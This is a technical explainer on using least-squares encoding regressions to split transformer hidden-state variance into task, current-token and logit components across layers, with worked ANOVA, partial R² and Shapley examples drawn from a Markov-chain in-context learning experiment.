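# Least-squares probe decomposition of in-context task signals across the layers of a language model

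## Task signals in hidden states and the experiment that separates them

Least-squares probe decomposition is a statistical method for analyzing what a language model's internal vectors contain. The analyst fits a regression that predicts each vector from three known facts: the rule that generated the text, the symbol the model has just read, and the prediction it makes next. The fit shows how much of the variation among the vectors each fact accounts for, and repeating it at every layer shows how these shares change with depth. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, applied the method to a small network they had trained on artificial sequences, so that they knew the rule behind every sequence.

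### In-context tasks and hidden states

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". A capable model continues with "Yellow", although nothing in the text identifies the right-hand words as colours. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model picks up a rule from examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. The model has to infer the in-context task, which is that rule or, more generally, the distribution that generated the prompt.

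Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, adopt a Bayesian account with two steps. The model first assigns a probability to each task that might lie behind the examples. It then answers the query using the rule of the likely task, or a weighted average if several tasks remain possible. If a model does work this way, it must carry information about the task internally from the first step to the second.

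Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector using attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer at a given position is the hidden state there. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into output logits, one score for each possible next token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns them into probabilities.

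In the fruit prompt, the hidden state at the final arrow has to reflect, at some layer, that the current token is an arrow, that the task is naming colours, and that "Yellow" probably comes next. All of this information is held in a single list of numbers, with no part labelled.

### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues looked for the task in the hidden state. They ran a model on a set of demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and copied the hidden state at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on the real query without demonstrations and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the copy. Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept around 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the copied state, the models reached 10 to 20 per cent. The copied state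 could also override the prompt. When the prompt's demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense but the copied state came from a task of forming gerunds, the model produced gerunds 95 per cent of the time.

They called the copied hidden state a task vector. As they acknowledge, Ilharco and colleagues had already coined the term for a direction in a model's weight space. The two have little in common beyond the name, and only the hidden-state sense matters here.

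At about the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the hidden state at the last token over many prompts of one task, instead of taking a single copy as Hendel and colleagues did. They added this average to the hidden state of a new prompt that contained no examples. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adding the antonym average at layer 12 produced correct antonyms 24.3 per cent of the time. They then built the function vector, which had a stronger effect, by summing the mean outputs of a few attention heads that had a large causal effect on the answer. Over six tasks without examples, GPT-J scored 5.5 per cent unaided, 9.5 per cent with the averaged hidden state and 57.5 per cent with the function vector.

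So a plain average of hidden states is a rather weak way to steer a large model, but it may not capture less about the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) compares the two constructions in newer models and concludes that they extract similar representations, although function vectors failed to induce tasks without examples in the Gemma 3 family. Task vectors also appear in small transformers trained from scratch, but Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found them often weak there and entangled with information about the query; a copied hidden state includes whatever else the model had encoded in it.

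Yan and colleagues therefore define the task vector statistically. Fix a layer. Write h(t) for the hidden state at position t and μ(t) for its mean over all sequences and all tasks. The task vector of task k is

θ(k) = mean of h(t) over sequences of task k − μ(t),

taken in the limit of long context, where the model has had ample evidence about the task. In practice they average over a window of roughly 15 to 30 late positions. Subtracting μ(t), or centring, removes whatever all prompts share at that position, and it makes the task vectors sum to zero, so that the vectors of three tasks lie in a plane. Averaging over many sequences washes out the current token too, provided that tokens occur about equally often under each task.

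The paper attributes this centred mean to earlier work, which is only loosely accurate. Hendel and colleagues used one hidden state per vector, and Todd and colleagues did not centre their mean. The difference is harmless when the aim is to trigger a task, but it matters when dividing variance, because an uncentred mean mixes what is specific to a task with what all the tasks share.

### Predicting the hidden state, or predicting from it

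Researchers usually study what a hidden state contains with a linear probe, a regression or classifier that predicts some factor of interest from the hidden state. This reference calls it a decoding probe. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used one on transformers trained on sequences from a process that has hidden states of its own. An ideal observer of such a process holds a belief, which is a probability for each state the process might be in. They fitted a linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream to these beliefs and found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal pattern that the theory predicts. Yan and colleagues count this among the work closest to theirs.

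A decoding probe can show that a factor is recoverable from the hidden state, but not how much of the hidden state's variance the factor explains. A factor that shifts the hidden state only slightly, along a direction in which nothing else varies, is perfectly decodable but explains almost none of the variance.

Measuring size requires a regression in the other direction, from known factors to the hidden state, which is called an encoding regression. Its outcome is the whole vector, and its residual is whatever the factors fail to predict. The "OLS probe" (ordinary least squares) of Yan and colleagues is an encoding regression, despite the word "probe". Han and colleagues use "task encoding" and "task decoding" differently, for two abilities that a transformer acquires in training: forming separable representations of tasks and applying the algorithm for each task.

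An encoding regression is also directly tied to how task vectors are defined. If its only predictors are task indicators, each task's least-squares coefficient is exactly that task's mean hidden state. Adding the current token as a predictor adjusts those means for differences in how often tokens appear under each task.

In an earlier decomposition by means, *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) wrote each hidden state as the sum of a global mean, an effect of its position, an effect of its sequence, and a residual. They noted the resemblance to two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), the standard method for dividing variation between two factors. The position and sequence effects were close to orthogonal in GPT-2 and BERT, with an average cosine of about 0.05, but less so in Llama 2, where the figure reached 0.32 on one dataset.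 Each sequence has its own effect regardless of its task, and the influence of the current token falls into the residual, so separating task from token requires data in which the analyst controls both.

### The Markov-chain experiment

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next token depends only on the current one. Its transition matrix has one row for each current token, and the row gives the probability of each possible next token. The Markov-chain experiment uses V = 6 tokens, so each matrix has six rows of six probabilities. Yan and colleagues drew K = 3 such matrices at random, sampling each row independently and uniformly from all probability distributions over six tokens. These three matrices are the tasks, and they stayed fixed from then on. To make each training sequence, the researchers picked one of the matrices, chose the first token uniformly at random and ran the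 chain for 192 tokens. The model receives only the tokens, without a label for the matrix that generated them.

The model is a transformer with 6 layers, 2 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 128 numbers. It was trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, or about 3.8 million sequences, which took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. There were only three tasks, each with over a million sequences, so the model had ample data to memorize the matrices.

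What would an ideal predictor do with such a sequence? If it knew the matrix, it would look up the row of the current token and ignore everything before it. It does not know the matrix, so it has to weigh the three by the evidence:

probability that token b comes next = Σ α(k) · P(k; a, b), summed over the three tasks k.

Here a is the current token, P(k; a, b) is the entry of matrix k for the step from a to b, and α(k) is the posterior probability of task k given the sequence so far. To compute the posterior, we multiply the probabilities of all observed steps under each matrix and rescale the three products to sum to one. If a step has probability 0.4 under one matrix and 0.1 under another, each occurrence multiplies the odds in favor of the first by four, and five occurrences multiply them by about a thousand. The posterior normally concentrates on a single task long before position 192.

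The whole history thus affects the best prediction through three weights that sum to one. Late in the context, these weights only identify one task, and the prediction is one of 3 × 6 = 18 rows.

The hidden state could contain more than the task and the current token, since a model may carry along much that it doesn't need for the next prediction, such as running counts of past steps. Yan and colleagues test whether the hidden state contains only these two things. This holds up well in their experiment, where the task and current token together leave at most 7.1 per cent of the hidden-state variance at the last position unexplained in any layer. The corresponding test fails badly for a transformer trained on sequences with a planted string of nested brackets, where no short window of tokens summarizes the past.

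### The additive hypothesis

If the hidden state late in the context depends on task and token, the simplest form the dependence could take is a sum:

h(t) ≈ μ(t) + θ(z) + ν(a).

Under the additive hypothesis, the hidden state at a given position is the sum of the mean at that position, the task vector of the true task z, and a token encoding ν(a) that depends only on the current token a. Switching tasks therefore shifts the hidden state by the same vector, whichever token the model has just read.

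Each of the eighteen combinations of task and token has a mean hidden state, called the cell mean. Seventeen independent vectors describe how the cell means differ from the overall mean. Two of them describe task effects, five describe token effects, and ten describe the interaction, which is the part of the differences that is not a task effect plus a token effect. Under the hypothesis, all ten interaction vectors are zero. For earlier positions in the context, where the task is still in doubt, Yan and colleagues replace θ(z) with a mixture of the three task vectors. The mixture's weights, called simplex coefficients, are nonnegative and sum to one.

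Yan and colleagues prove that two further transformer blocks can turn an additive hidden state into a close approximation of the ideal prediction, even though that prediction is not additive. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the task vectors and token encodings are linearly independent. Its key step uses one unit for each of the 18 task-token combinations. Each unit adds 1 if its task is present and 1 if its token is present, subtracts 1, and passes on the result only if it is positive. The unit is therefore active only when both match, and it can then write out the corresponding row. The proof shows that transformer layers can do this but gives no evidence that the trained model does.

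Additivity must fail somewhere before the output, though. The correct logits are the logarithms of one row (up to a constant), and because the rows are independent draws, there is no reason to expect the logits to split into a task part and a token part. Independent draws spread their variance evenly, on average, over the 17 differences, which would put 10/17 of the variance (about 59 per cent) in the interaction.

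The measured hidden states move in that direction. With layers numbered from 0 to 5, the interaction makes up less than 2 per cent of the variation among cell means through layer 2, then 12.5 per cent at layer 3, 42 per cent at layer 4 and 51 per cent at layer 5. The additive form with simplex coefficients fits most layers almost perfectly but explains only 60 per cent of the variance at layer 4 and 52 per cent at layer 5. The interaction's 51 per cent share at layer 5 is fairly close to the 59 per cent that a bare prediction would give, but this is only weak evidence because results from three random matrices can differ considerably from an average.

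An ANOVA measures the size of the interaction but doesn't identify its content. The late layers might hold a separate set of token encodings for each task, or a partly formed version of the model's upcoming prediction. Yan and colleagues designed their regression to distinguish these possibilities by including the model's output logits as a predictor alongside the task and the current token.

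## Fitting the regression and dividing the variance

Yan and colleagues fit a separate ordinary least-squares regression at each layer, which any statistics package can do in seconds. Most of the judgement is in preparing the data and interpreting the variance shares.

### Preparing the hidden states

They ran the trained model on 8,192 sequences from the Markov-chain experiment and kept positions 170 to 189. At each of these twenty positions they recorded the task, the current token, the six logits and the hidden state after every layer. Pooling the positions gives 163,840 hidden states per layer.

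The regression uses a late window of the context, as in the estimation of task vectors, because the posterior has normally concentrated on one task by then. Earlier, uncertainty about the task may place the hidden state between two task means, which would add to the unexplained variance.

Next they average the hidden states at each position across sequences and subtract that mean from every hidden state at that position. The model uses rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention heads by an angle that depends on the token's position. This can make hidden states drift along the sequence for reasons unrelated to task or token. Without the subtraction, the drift would add to the total variance and lower every share.

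Subtracting position means is almost the same as giving each position its own indicator in the regression, but holding a factor constant requires removing its influence from the predictors, while removing it from the outcome is optional. This follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out. Yan and colleagues describe removing position from the outcome only. This makes little difference in their design because every sequence keeps its task throughout, so the mix of tasks is identical at all twenty positions, and the mix of tokens hardly changes so late in a chain. If some tasks had longer prompts than others, the analyst would also have to subtract position means from the predictors.

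### The regression equation and its solution

For one layer, the equation is

h̄(t) = W_task e(z) + W_token e(a) + W_logit ℓ(t) + b + ε(t).

Here h̄(t) is the hidden state minus its position mean, b is an intercept and ε(t) is the residual. All three are vectors of 128 numbers. The two indicators in e(z) encode the task as (1, 0) for the first task, (0, 1) for the second and (0, 0) for the third. The five indicators in e(a) encode the current token in the same way, with all zeros for the sixth token. The logits ℓ(t) enter as six numeric predictors. Each W is a matrix with 128 rows and one column per predictor.

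Three tasks get only two indicators because three would always sum to one and so duplicate the constant column that carries the intercept. One could then add any vector to all three task coefficients, subtract it from the intercept and make the same predictions, so least squares would have no unique solution. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, states the general condition that the columns must be linearly independent. Dropping one indicator per factor satisfies it. Which indicator one drops affects the coefficients but not the fitted values or residuals, so every variance share stays the same.

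The equation needs an intercept even though the hidden states now average zero, because the indicators and the logits do not.

Without the logits, the regression would assign any partly formed prediction in the hidden state to the task, the token or the residual. Unlike the task and the token, the logits are computed from the hidden states, so their coefficients describe association rather than influence. Adding the same constant to all six logits does not change the predicted probabilities, so only five of their six dimensions affect the prediction.

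To solve the equation, stack the predictors into a matrix X with 163,840 rows and 14 columns (one constant, two for the task, five for the token and six for the logits). Stack the hidden states into a matrix H with the same rows and 128 columns. Least squares chooses the coefficient matrix B that makes the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations,

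Xᵀ(H − XB) = 0,

under which the residuals are orthogonal to every predictor. Their solution is

B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀH.

Each column of B depends on only one column of H, so the fit is equivalent to 128 separate regressions, one for each coordinate of the hidden state, all using the same predictors.

Late in the context, the 18 cell means describe each coordinate almost completely. The task and token indicators can't fit the ten interaction dimensions of those means, and the six logits can cover at most six of the ten. The equation therefore can't fit an arbitrary interaction, but almost any six columns added to the indicators would fit part of it if they varied from cell to cell.

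*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the hidden states of speech and text models similarly, but with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The penalty stabilizes the fit when predictors are numerous or nearly redundant. With 14 columns and over 160,000 rows, it would add little stability here, and it would break the exact link between coefficients and class means.

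### Coefficients are contrasts with the omitted task

We can illustrate the coefficients with a single coordinate of the hidden state, two tasks (A and B) and two tokens (x and y). All four task-token combinations are equally common, and the coordinate is constant within each.

| | Token x | Token y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Task B | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Mean | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

Leave out the logits for now, and omit the indicators for task B and token y. With intercept b, coefficient w for task A and coefficient v for token x, the normal equations are

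4b + 2w + 2v = 18
2b + 2w + v = 4
2b + w + 2v = 6,

and their solution is b = 8.5, w = −5 and v = −3. The intercept is the fitted value for the omitted combination, task B with token y. The coefficient of −5 means that task A lies 5 below task B at the same token. Task B has no coefficient of its own, or equivalently a coefficient of zero, but that is a result of the coding and doesn't mean that the hidden state lacks a component for task B. Psychologists know this scheme as treatment coding. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018) explains that when the condition is the only predictor, the intercept is the mean of the baseline condition.

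To turn contrasts into task vectors, average the coefficients over all tasks, counting the omitted one as zero, and subtract the average from each. In the example the average of −5 and 0 is −2.5, which gives −2.5 for task A and +2.5 for task B. These are the task means, 2 and 7, minus the overall mean of 4.5. With three tasks and the third omitted, the coefficients are w(1), w(2) and 0, and the re-centred vectors are

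θ(1) = w(1) − m, θ(2) = w(2) − m, θ(3) = −m, where m = (w(1) + w(2))/3.

Skipping the centring step can badly distort the geometry. Suppose the three task means form an equilateral triangle. Any two centred task vectors then have a cosine of −0.5. The two raw coefficients are both measured from the omitted task's mean, so their cosine is +0.5, and the tasks would appear to share a common direction.

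### When the regression returns class means

A regression on the task alone returns the class means. This is easiest to see with all three task indicators and no intercept, which produces the same fitted values. No hidden state belongs to two tasks, so XᵀX is a diagonal matrix with the number of hidden states of each task on its diagonal. XᵀH contains the sum of the hidden states of each task. Multiplying XᵀH by the inverse of XᵀX divides each sum by its count, which gives the mean hidden state of each task. Yan and colleagues use this equivalence to argue that a linear probe on task labels and an average over prompts are the same estimator of the task vector.

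Adding the token indicators does not change the estimated task difference as long as each token is equally common under every task, as in the example. Now suppose that token x makes up three quarters of the tokens under task A and one quarter under task B. The mean for task A becomes 1.5 and the mean for task B becomes 8, a difference of 6.5, although none of the four cell means has changed. A regression on both task and token still gives a difference of 5, because it compares the tasks at the same token, where they differ by 4 (at x) and by 6 (at y). The extra 1.5 comes from the token. Token y lies 3 above token x in this fit, and its share of the tokens is 0.5 higher under task B than under task A, which gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. By Cochran's formula, the coefficient from the short regression (task alone) equals the one from the long regression (task and token) plus the effect of the omitted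 predictor times its association with the included one.

By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a predictor's coefficient in any joint regression is the one it would get after regressing it on all the other predictors and keeping only the residual. When tokens are balanced across tasks, the token indicators don't predict the task, so the residual is the task indicator minus its mean, and the coefficients are differences between class means. When the predictors are correlated, the residual contains only the part of the task indicator that the other predictors don't explain.

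In the Markov-chain experiment the task and token indicators are nearly unrelated, with an R² of 0.028 between them, so adding the token barely disturbs the class means. The logits are another matter, since their R² with the task is 0.36. Suppose the small example has one more predictor, a score that is 1 for task B with token y and 0 elsewhere, as a stand-in for a logit. The equation

1 + 4 (if task B) + 2 (if token y) + 2 × score

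now reproduces all four cell means, and the difference between the tasks has dropped from 5 to 4. It has become the difference between tasks when both the token and the score are equal, which in this case only token x can supply. The task coefficients of the full equation, even after re-centring, are therefore not task vectors as defined earlier. For those, the analyst should use class means, or a regression on task and token without the logits.

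### Analysis of variance and the interaction share

The additive regression predicts 0.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 8.5 for the four cells and misses each by half a unit, because moving from token x to token y adds 2 under task A but 4 under task B. Two-way analysis of variance measures this failure. Write θ(k) for the mean of task k minus the overall mean, and ν(a) for the mean of token a minus the overall mean. With K tasks, V tokens and equal weight for each cell, the squared distances of the cell means from the overall mean split exactly into three sums:

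total among cell means = V Σ‖θ(k)‖² + K Σ‖ν(a)‖² + Σ‖cell mean − overall mean − θ(k) − ν(a)‖².

The first sum is for the task, the second for the token and the third for the interaction. In the example, the task effects are ±2.5, so the first sum is 2 × (6.25 + 6.25) = 25. The token effects are ±1.5, so the second is 2 × (2.25 + 2.25) = 9. The four residuals each have size 0.5, so the third is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The total is 35. The interaction share is the third sum divided by the total, which is 1/35, or about 3 per cent.

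This share has a different denominator from R². It refers only to variation among the cell means, whereas R² also counts the variation of hidden states within a cell. If all cells are equally common, the two are connected by

R² of the additive regression = (1 − share of variance within cells) × (1 − interaction share).

The connection between the regression and the analysis of variance is only approximate when token frequencies are unequal, because the analysis of variance weights rare and common tokens equally, while the regression weights every hidden state equally.

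Cell means exist only for discrete tokens. Yan and colleagues also trained a 16-layer transformer on linear regression problems, in which a task is a hidden list of six weights, each input x is a list of six random numbers, and the target is their weighted sum plus noise. No input ever repeats, so they replace the token encoding with a linear function of the input and compare two models:

additive: h(t) = μ(t) + θ(k) + B x
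full: h(t) = μ(t) + θ(k) + B(k) x.

In the additive model, all tasks share the slope matrix B, while the full model has a separate slope matrix for each task. For a continuous input, this difference in slopes between tasks is the interaction. The full model includes it by adding the products of the task indicators and the inputs as columns in the regression. The interaction share is then (R²_full − R²_additive)/R²_full.

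For example, a coordinate might equal −2 + x under task A and 2 + 3x under task B, where x has mean 0 and variance 1 and the tasks are equally common. The offsets contribute a variance of 4, the average slope of 2 contributes another 4, and the deviations of ±1 from that slope contribute 1, so the interaction share is 1/9. Centering the inputs at zero matters because the offset θ(k) is the task effect at x = 0, and shifting the origin of x would change it whenever the slopes differ. The method also assumes that the hidden state depends linearly on the input, so any curved dependence goes into the residual, even if it differs between tasks.

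### Marginal and partial R²

For a vector outcome, R² generalizes to one minus the summed squared length of the residuals divided by the summed squared length of the centred hidden states. Yan and colleagues do not specify how they combine the 128 coordinates. Pooling the sums of squares this way would match their analysis of variance and make the result independent of the choice of axes in the hidden space. Averaging 128 separate R² values could give a very different number. If one coordinate has variance 100 and an R² of 0.9, and another has variance 1 and an R² of 0.1, the pooled value is 0.89 but the average is 0.5.

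The marginal R² of a group of predictors is the R² of a regression on that group alone, with an intercept. In the two-by-two example it is 25/35 = 0.71 for the task and 9/35 = 0.26 for the token. These sum to 0.97, the R² of the additive regression, because the two factors are uncorrelated. *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) states the general rule that separate R² values sum to the joint R² when the predictors are uncorrelated, a decomposition that is not available when they are correlated.

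The partial R² of group A is

partial R² = (R²_joint − R²_without A)/(1 − R²_without A).

The numerator is the gain in R² from adding A to the other groups. The denominator is the share of variance that the other groups leave unexplained. In the example, the token alone leaves 26 of the 35 units unexplained. Adding the task explains 25 of those, so the task's partial R² is 25/26 = 0.96. The task alone leaves 10 units unexplained, and adding the token explains 9 of them, so the token's partial R² is 0.90.

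The two partial R² values have different denominators, 26 units for the task and 10 for the token, so their sum of 1.86 is not a share of the variance. The token can therefore have a partial R² of 0.90, close to the task's 0.96, while accounting for only about a third as much variance.

The partial R² can also be calculated from residuals. Regressing the hidden states and the predictors in A separately on the other groups gives two sets of residuals, and the partial R² is the R² from regressing the hidden-state residuals on the predictor residuals. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses this approach to isolate the variance in brain activity that one representation explains beyond another, then estimates the shared part by subtracting the unique parts from the total. That subtraction is exact only if every term is a fraction of the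 same original variance, so an R² computed on residuals has to be rescaled first.

Partial R² is useful despite its shifting denominator because shares of the total variability can be hard to compare. The primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains that, in experiments generally, total variability depends on what else varies in the study, which makes these shares hard to compare between studies. They are hard to compare between layers for the same reason. If the token effects in the example doubled, their sum of squares would rise from 9 to 36 and the marginal R² of the task would fall from 0.71 to 0.40, although the task effect was unchanged. Its partial R² would still be 0.96.

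The price is that partial R² depends heavily on how little variance remains. Suppose the hidden states also varied within cells, adding 10 units that nothing explains. The partial R² of the task would drop from 0.96 to 25/36, or 0.69. When the joint fit is nearly perfect, even a small contribution can have a high partial R². To convert a partial value back into a share of the total variance, use

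gain in R² = (1 − R²_joint) × partial R²/(1 − partial R²).

With a joint R² of 0.95, a partial R² of 0.7 corresponds to a gain of 0.12, and a partial R² of 0.9 to a gain of 0.45. The second gain is almost four times the first, although the partial R² values are much closer together.

### Dividing what the predictors share

The logits overlap with both other groups, so no single list of shares is correct for the full regression. The example with the added score is small enough to compute the variance explained by every combination of predictors. The task alone explains 25 of the 35 units of variance, the token alone 9, and the score alone 27. Task and token together explain 34, task and score 33, token and score 27, and all three explain 35.

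| | Marginal R² | Gain when added last | Partial R² | Order-averaged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.71 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Token | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.77 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Sum | 1.74 | 0.31 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The partial values are useless here. The joint fit is perfect, so any group that contributes anything of its own gets the maximum.

The simplest alternative is the gain when a group is added last, also called its unique increment. Shen and colleagues use it to compare different kinds of features. In one speech model, their decoding probes recovered the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3 per cent, but these accuracies are not on a common scale. Removing each feature set from an encoding regression and measuring the loss of fit puts them on one. The increment also suits questions about what one group adds to another.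 *Local learning is all you need* (2026) measures how much the decoder of a vision network explains of brain responses beyond its encoder by subtracting the encoder's R² from the joint R². However, the increment excludes the variance that groups share. The increments in the table add up to 0.31, which leaves more than two thirds of the variance unassigned. The score's share can correctly be reported as 77 per cent when it is fitted alone or 3 per cent when it is added last.

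Averaging each group's gain in R² over all possible orders of entry divides the whole joint R² among the groups. The order matters because a group's gain depends on what is already in the regression. The task adds 25 units if it comes first or directly after the token, 6 after the score alone and 8 after both. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this averaging. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) explains that the average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players, with predictors as the players and R² as the proceeds. For two overlapping predictors, it splits the shared part equally, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows. In this regression the players should be the three groups, not the 13 separate columns, because the meaning of a single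 indicator depends on which category is omitted. Grouping also reduces the number of regressions per layer from thousands to seven, not counting the empty one.

This method is attractive because the shares add up to the total, but the equal split is a convention that the data do not determine. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, compares the Shapley value with another rule for the same purpose, the proportionate value. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) raises a more damaging objection. If an outcome depends on one variable and the analyst includes d perfectly correlated copies of it, each copy receives only 1/d of the credit, so a variable that matters can appear unimportant. Similarly, entering the score twice under two names in the example lowers the task's share from 0.46 to 0.38, although the hidden states are the same and the duplicate adds no information.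 Adding the predicted probabilities alongside the logits could lower the task's share in the same way.

Commonality analysis, or variance partitioning, reports shared variance separately instead of dividing it among the predictors. Neuroscientists often use it to predict brain activity from correlated features of a stimulus, and the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes it in terms of overlapping sets. With two groups of predictors, three regressions are enough. *Mind the Gap* (2025) fits one model on sound features, one on meaning features and one on both, then uses them to calculate two unique parts and one shared part. With three groups, there are seven parts. In the example, 8 units of variance are unique to the task, 2 to the token and 1 to the score. The part shared only by task and score is 17, the part shared only by token and score is 7, the part shared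 only by task and token is −2, and the part shared by all three is 2.

Unlike the overlap between two sets, the overlap between predictors in a regression can be negative. Once the score is in the equation, the task alone adds 6 units and the token alone adds none, but together they add 8, so their overlap is −2. Statisticians call this suppression, in which one predictor removes irrelevant variation from another and makes it more useful. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that suppression can inflate both the joint fit and the estimates of unique variance. The parts of a commonality analysis are differences between R² values, so a diagram of overlapping areas represents them only roughly.

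Commonality analysis still has the most in its favour for hidden states, because the overlap is itself of interest. In the example, the task explains 25 units as the only predictor and shares 17 of them with the score only, which is useful to know when asking whether a layer has merged the task into its prediction. The analysis also needs no regressions beyond those for the measures that Yan and colleagues chose, because the three marginal values, the three partial values and the joint R² for a layer determine all seven parts.

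If the aim is a single division of the variance, there is also good reason to fix the order in which the predictors enter instead of averaging over orders. The task and token should enter first because the generating process sets them and the model computes the logits from its representation of them. That order assigns 25 units to the task, 9 to the token and 1 to the score, and the score's unit is exactly the interaction that the additive model missed. In the full regression, the gain from adding the logits last measures what they explain beyond an additive model of task and token, and their partial R² expresses that gain as a fraction of the variance that model leaves unexplained.

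## What the decomposition finds from layer to layer

In the Markov-chain experiment, the regression on task, token and logits explains 92 to 97 per cent of the hidden-state variance at every layer, but the contributions of the three groups change with depth. The current token accounts for almost all of the explained variance in the first two layers. A task effect appears at layer 2, and by layer 5 the logits explain most of the variance that the sum of the task and token effects does not.

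The table lists the partial R² values from Yan and colleagues, along with the interaction share and the share of total variance within cells from their analysis of variance. A dash marks a value that appears in the paper only in a plot.

| Layer | Task, partial R² | Token, partial R² | Logits, partial R² | Interaction share | Within-cell share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.04–0.05 | < 0.001 | 0.037 |
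| 1 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.004 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.36 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.89–0.94 | – | 0.125 | 0.012 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0.420 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.512 | 0.005 |

The regression figures come from one trained model and one draw of three transition matrices, so a difference of a few hundredths between layers means little.

### The order in which the components appear

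As expected, the token dominates at first, because the residual stream starts as an embedding of the current token and the early layers have added little to it. The sudden appearance of the task signal at layer 2 needs more explanation.

The delay probably arises because the model has to count pairs of successive tokens to tell apart transition matrices, which differ in how likely each step is. This would normally take two rounds of attention, one to bring the identity of the previous token to each position and another to pool the pairs over the whole context. One round is enough in the dice experiment, which Yan and colleagues ran on a transformer of the same size. Each task there is a list of six probabilities from which every token is drawn independently, so the model only needs to count single tokens.

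Yan and colleagues also trained models on chains in which the next token depends on the last two or three tokens. The simplex coefficients agreed best with the ideal posterior at layer 3 when the next token depended on one or two tokens, and one layer deeper, at layer 4, when it depended on three.

The within-cell share peaks at 7.1 per cent in layer 1, just before the task signal appears. This could be because layer 1 holds pieces of the history, such as the previous token, that the model has not yet used to identify the task. Nobody has checked what this variance contains, and other explanations are possible.

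From layer 3 onwards, the interaction grows and the logits explain more. Yan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model first infers the task and then re-encodes it for next-token prediction.

Evidence for the first half of that sequence comes from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), whose patching experiments indicate that a transformer predicts the next state from the posterior over tasks carried by its task vector. The study also tested whether this vector encodes the true task or the statistics of token pairs. Because a vector optimized for one purpose may contain some of the other information by accident, the study compared its decoders with decoders given vectors optimized for the opposite purpose. By this standard, the transformers encoded the identity of the task and not the pair statistics, as expected if they use those statistics only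 to identify the task.

Hendel and colleagues found some evidence of the same order in large pretrained models. They projected task vectors from intermediate layers onto the vocabulary, as if they were final hidden states, and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. For translation from French to English, these included "English" and "translate", although neither word occurred in the prompt. The vector at that depth seems to represent the task itself. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just the top few tokens and the method worked for only some tasks.

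### From partial R² to shares of the total variance

The task's partial R² falls by two fifths, from 0.70 at layer 2 to 0.42 at layer 5, but this may not match the change in the task component's size because partial R² has a different denominator at each layer. To compare layers, we need the task's gain in R², which is its unique share of the total variance.

The published figures are enough for an estimate. At layer 5, the additive model of task and token explains

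0.995 × 0.488 = 0.486

of the variance, where 0.995 is one minus the within-cell share and 0.488 is one minus the interaction share. This leaves 0.514. The logits explain 86 per cent of that remainder, or 0.442, so the joint R² is about 0.928. The conversion formula then gives the task's gain as

0.072 × 0.42/0.58 = 0.052.

The same steps at layer 2 give an additive R² of 0.953, a joint R² of 0.970 and a task gain of 0.030 × 0.70/0.30 = 0.071. So the task's unique share of the total variance is about 7 per cent at layer 2 and 5 per cent at layer 5.

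All the figures in the next table are approximate results of this arithmetic, not values that Yan and colleagues report. The ranges at layers 3 and 4 rely on their statements that the joint R² stays between 0.92 and 0.97 and that the partial R² of the logits rises at every layer. The task's range at layer 4 also assumes that the task's partial R² there lies between its values at layers 3 and 5.

| Layer | Additive R² | Joint R² | Task's unique share | Logits' unique share |
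|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.1–0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.2–0.4% | 0.3–0.4% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.92–0.97 | 7–20% | 6–11% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.92–0.94 | 4–20% | 34–36% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 5% | 44% |

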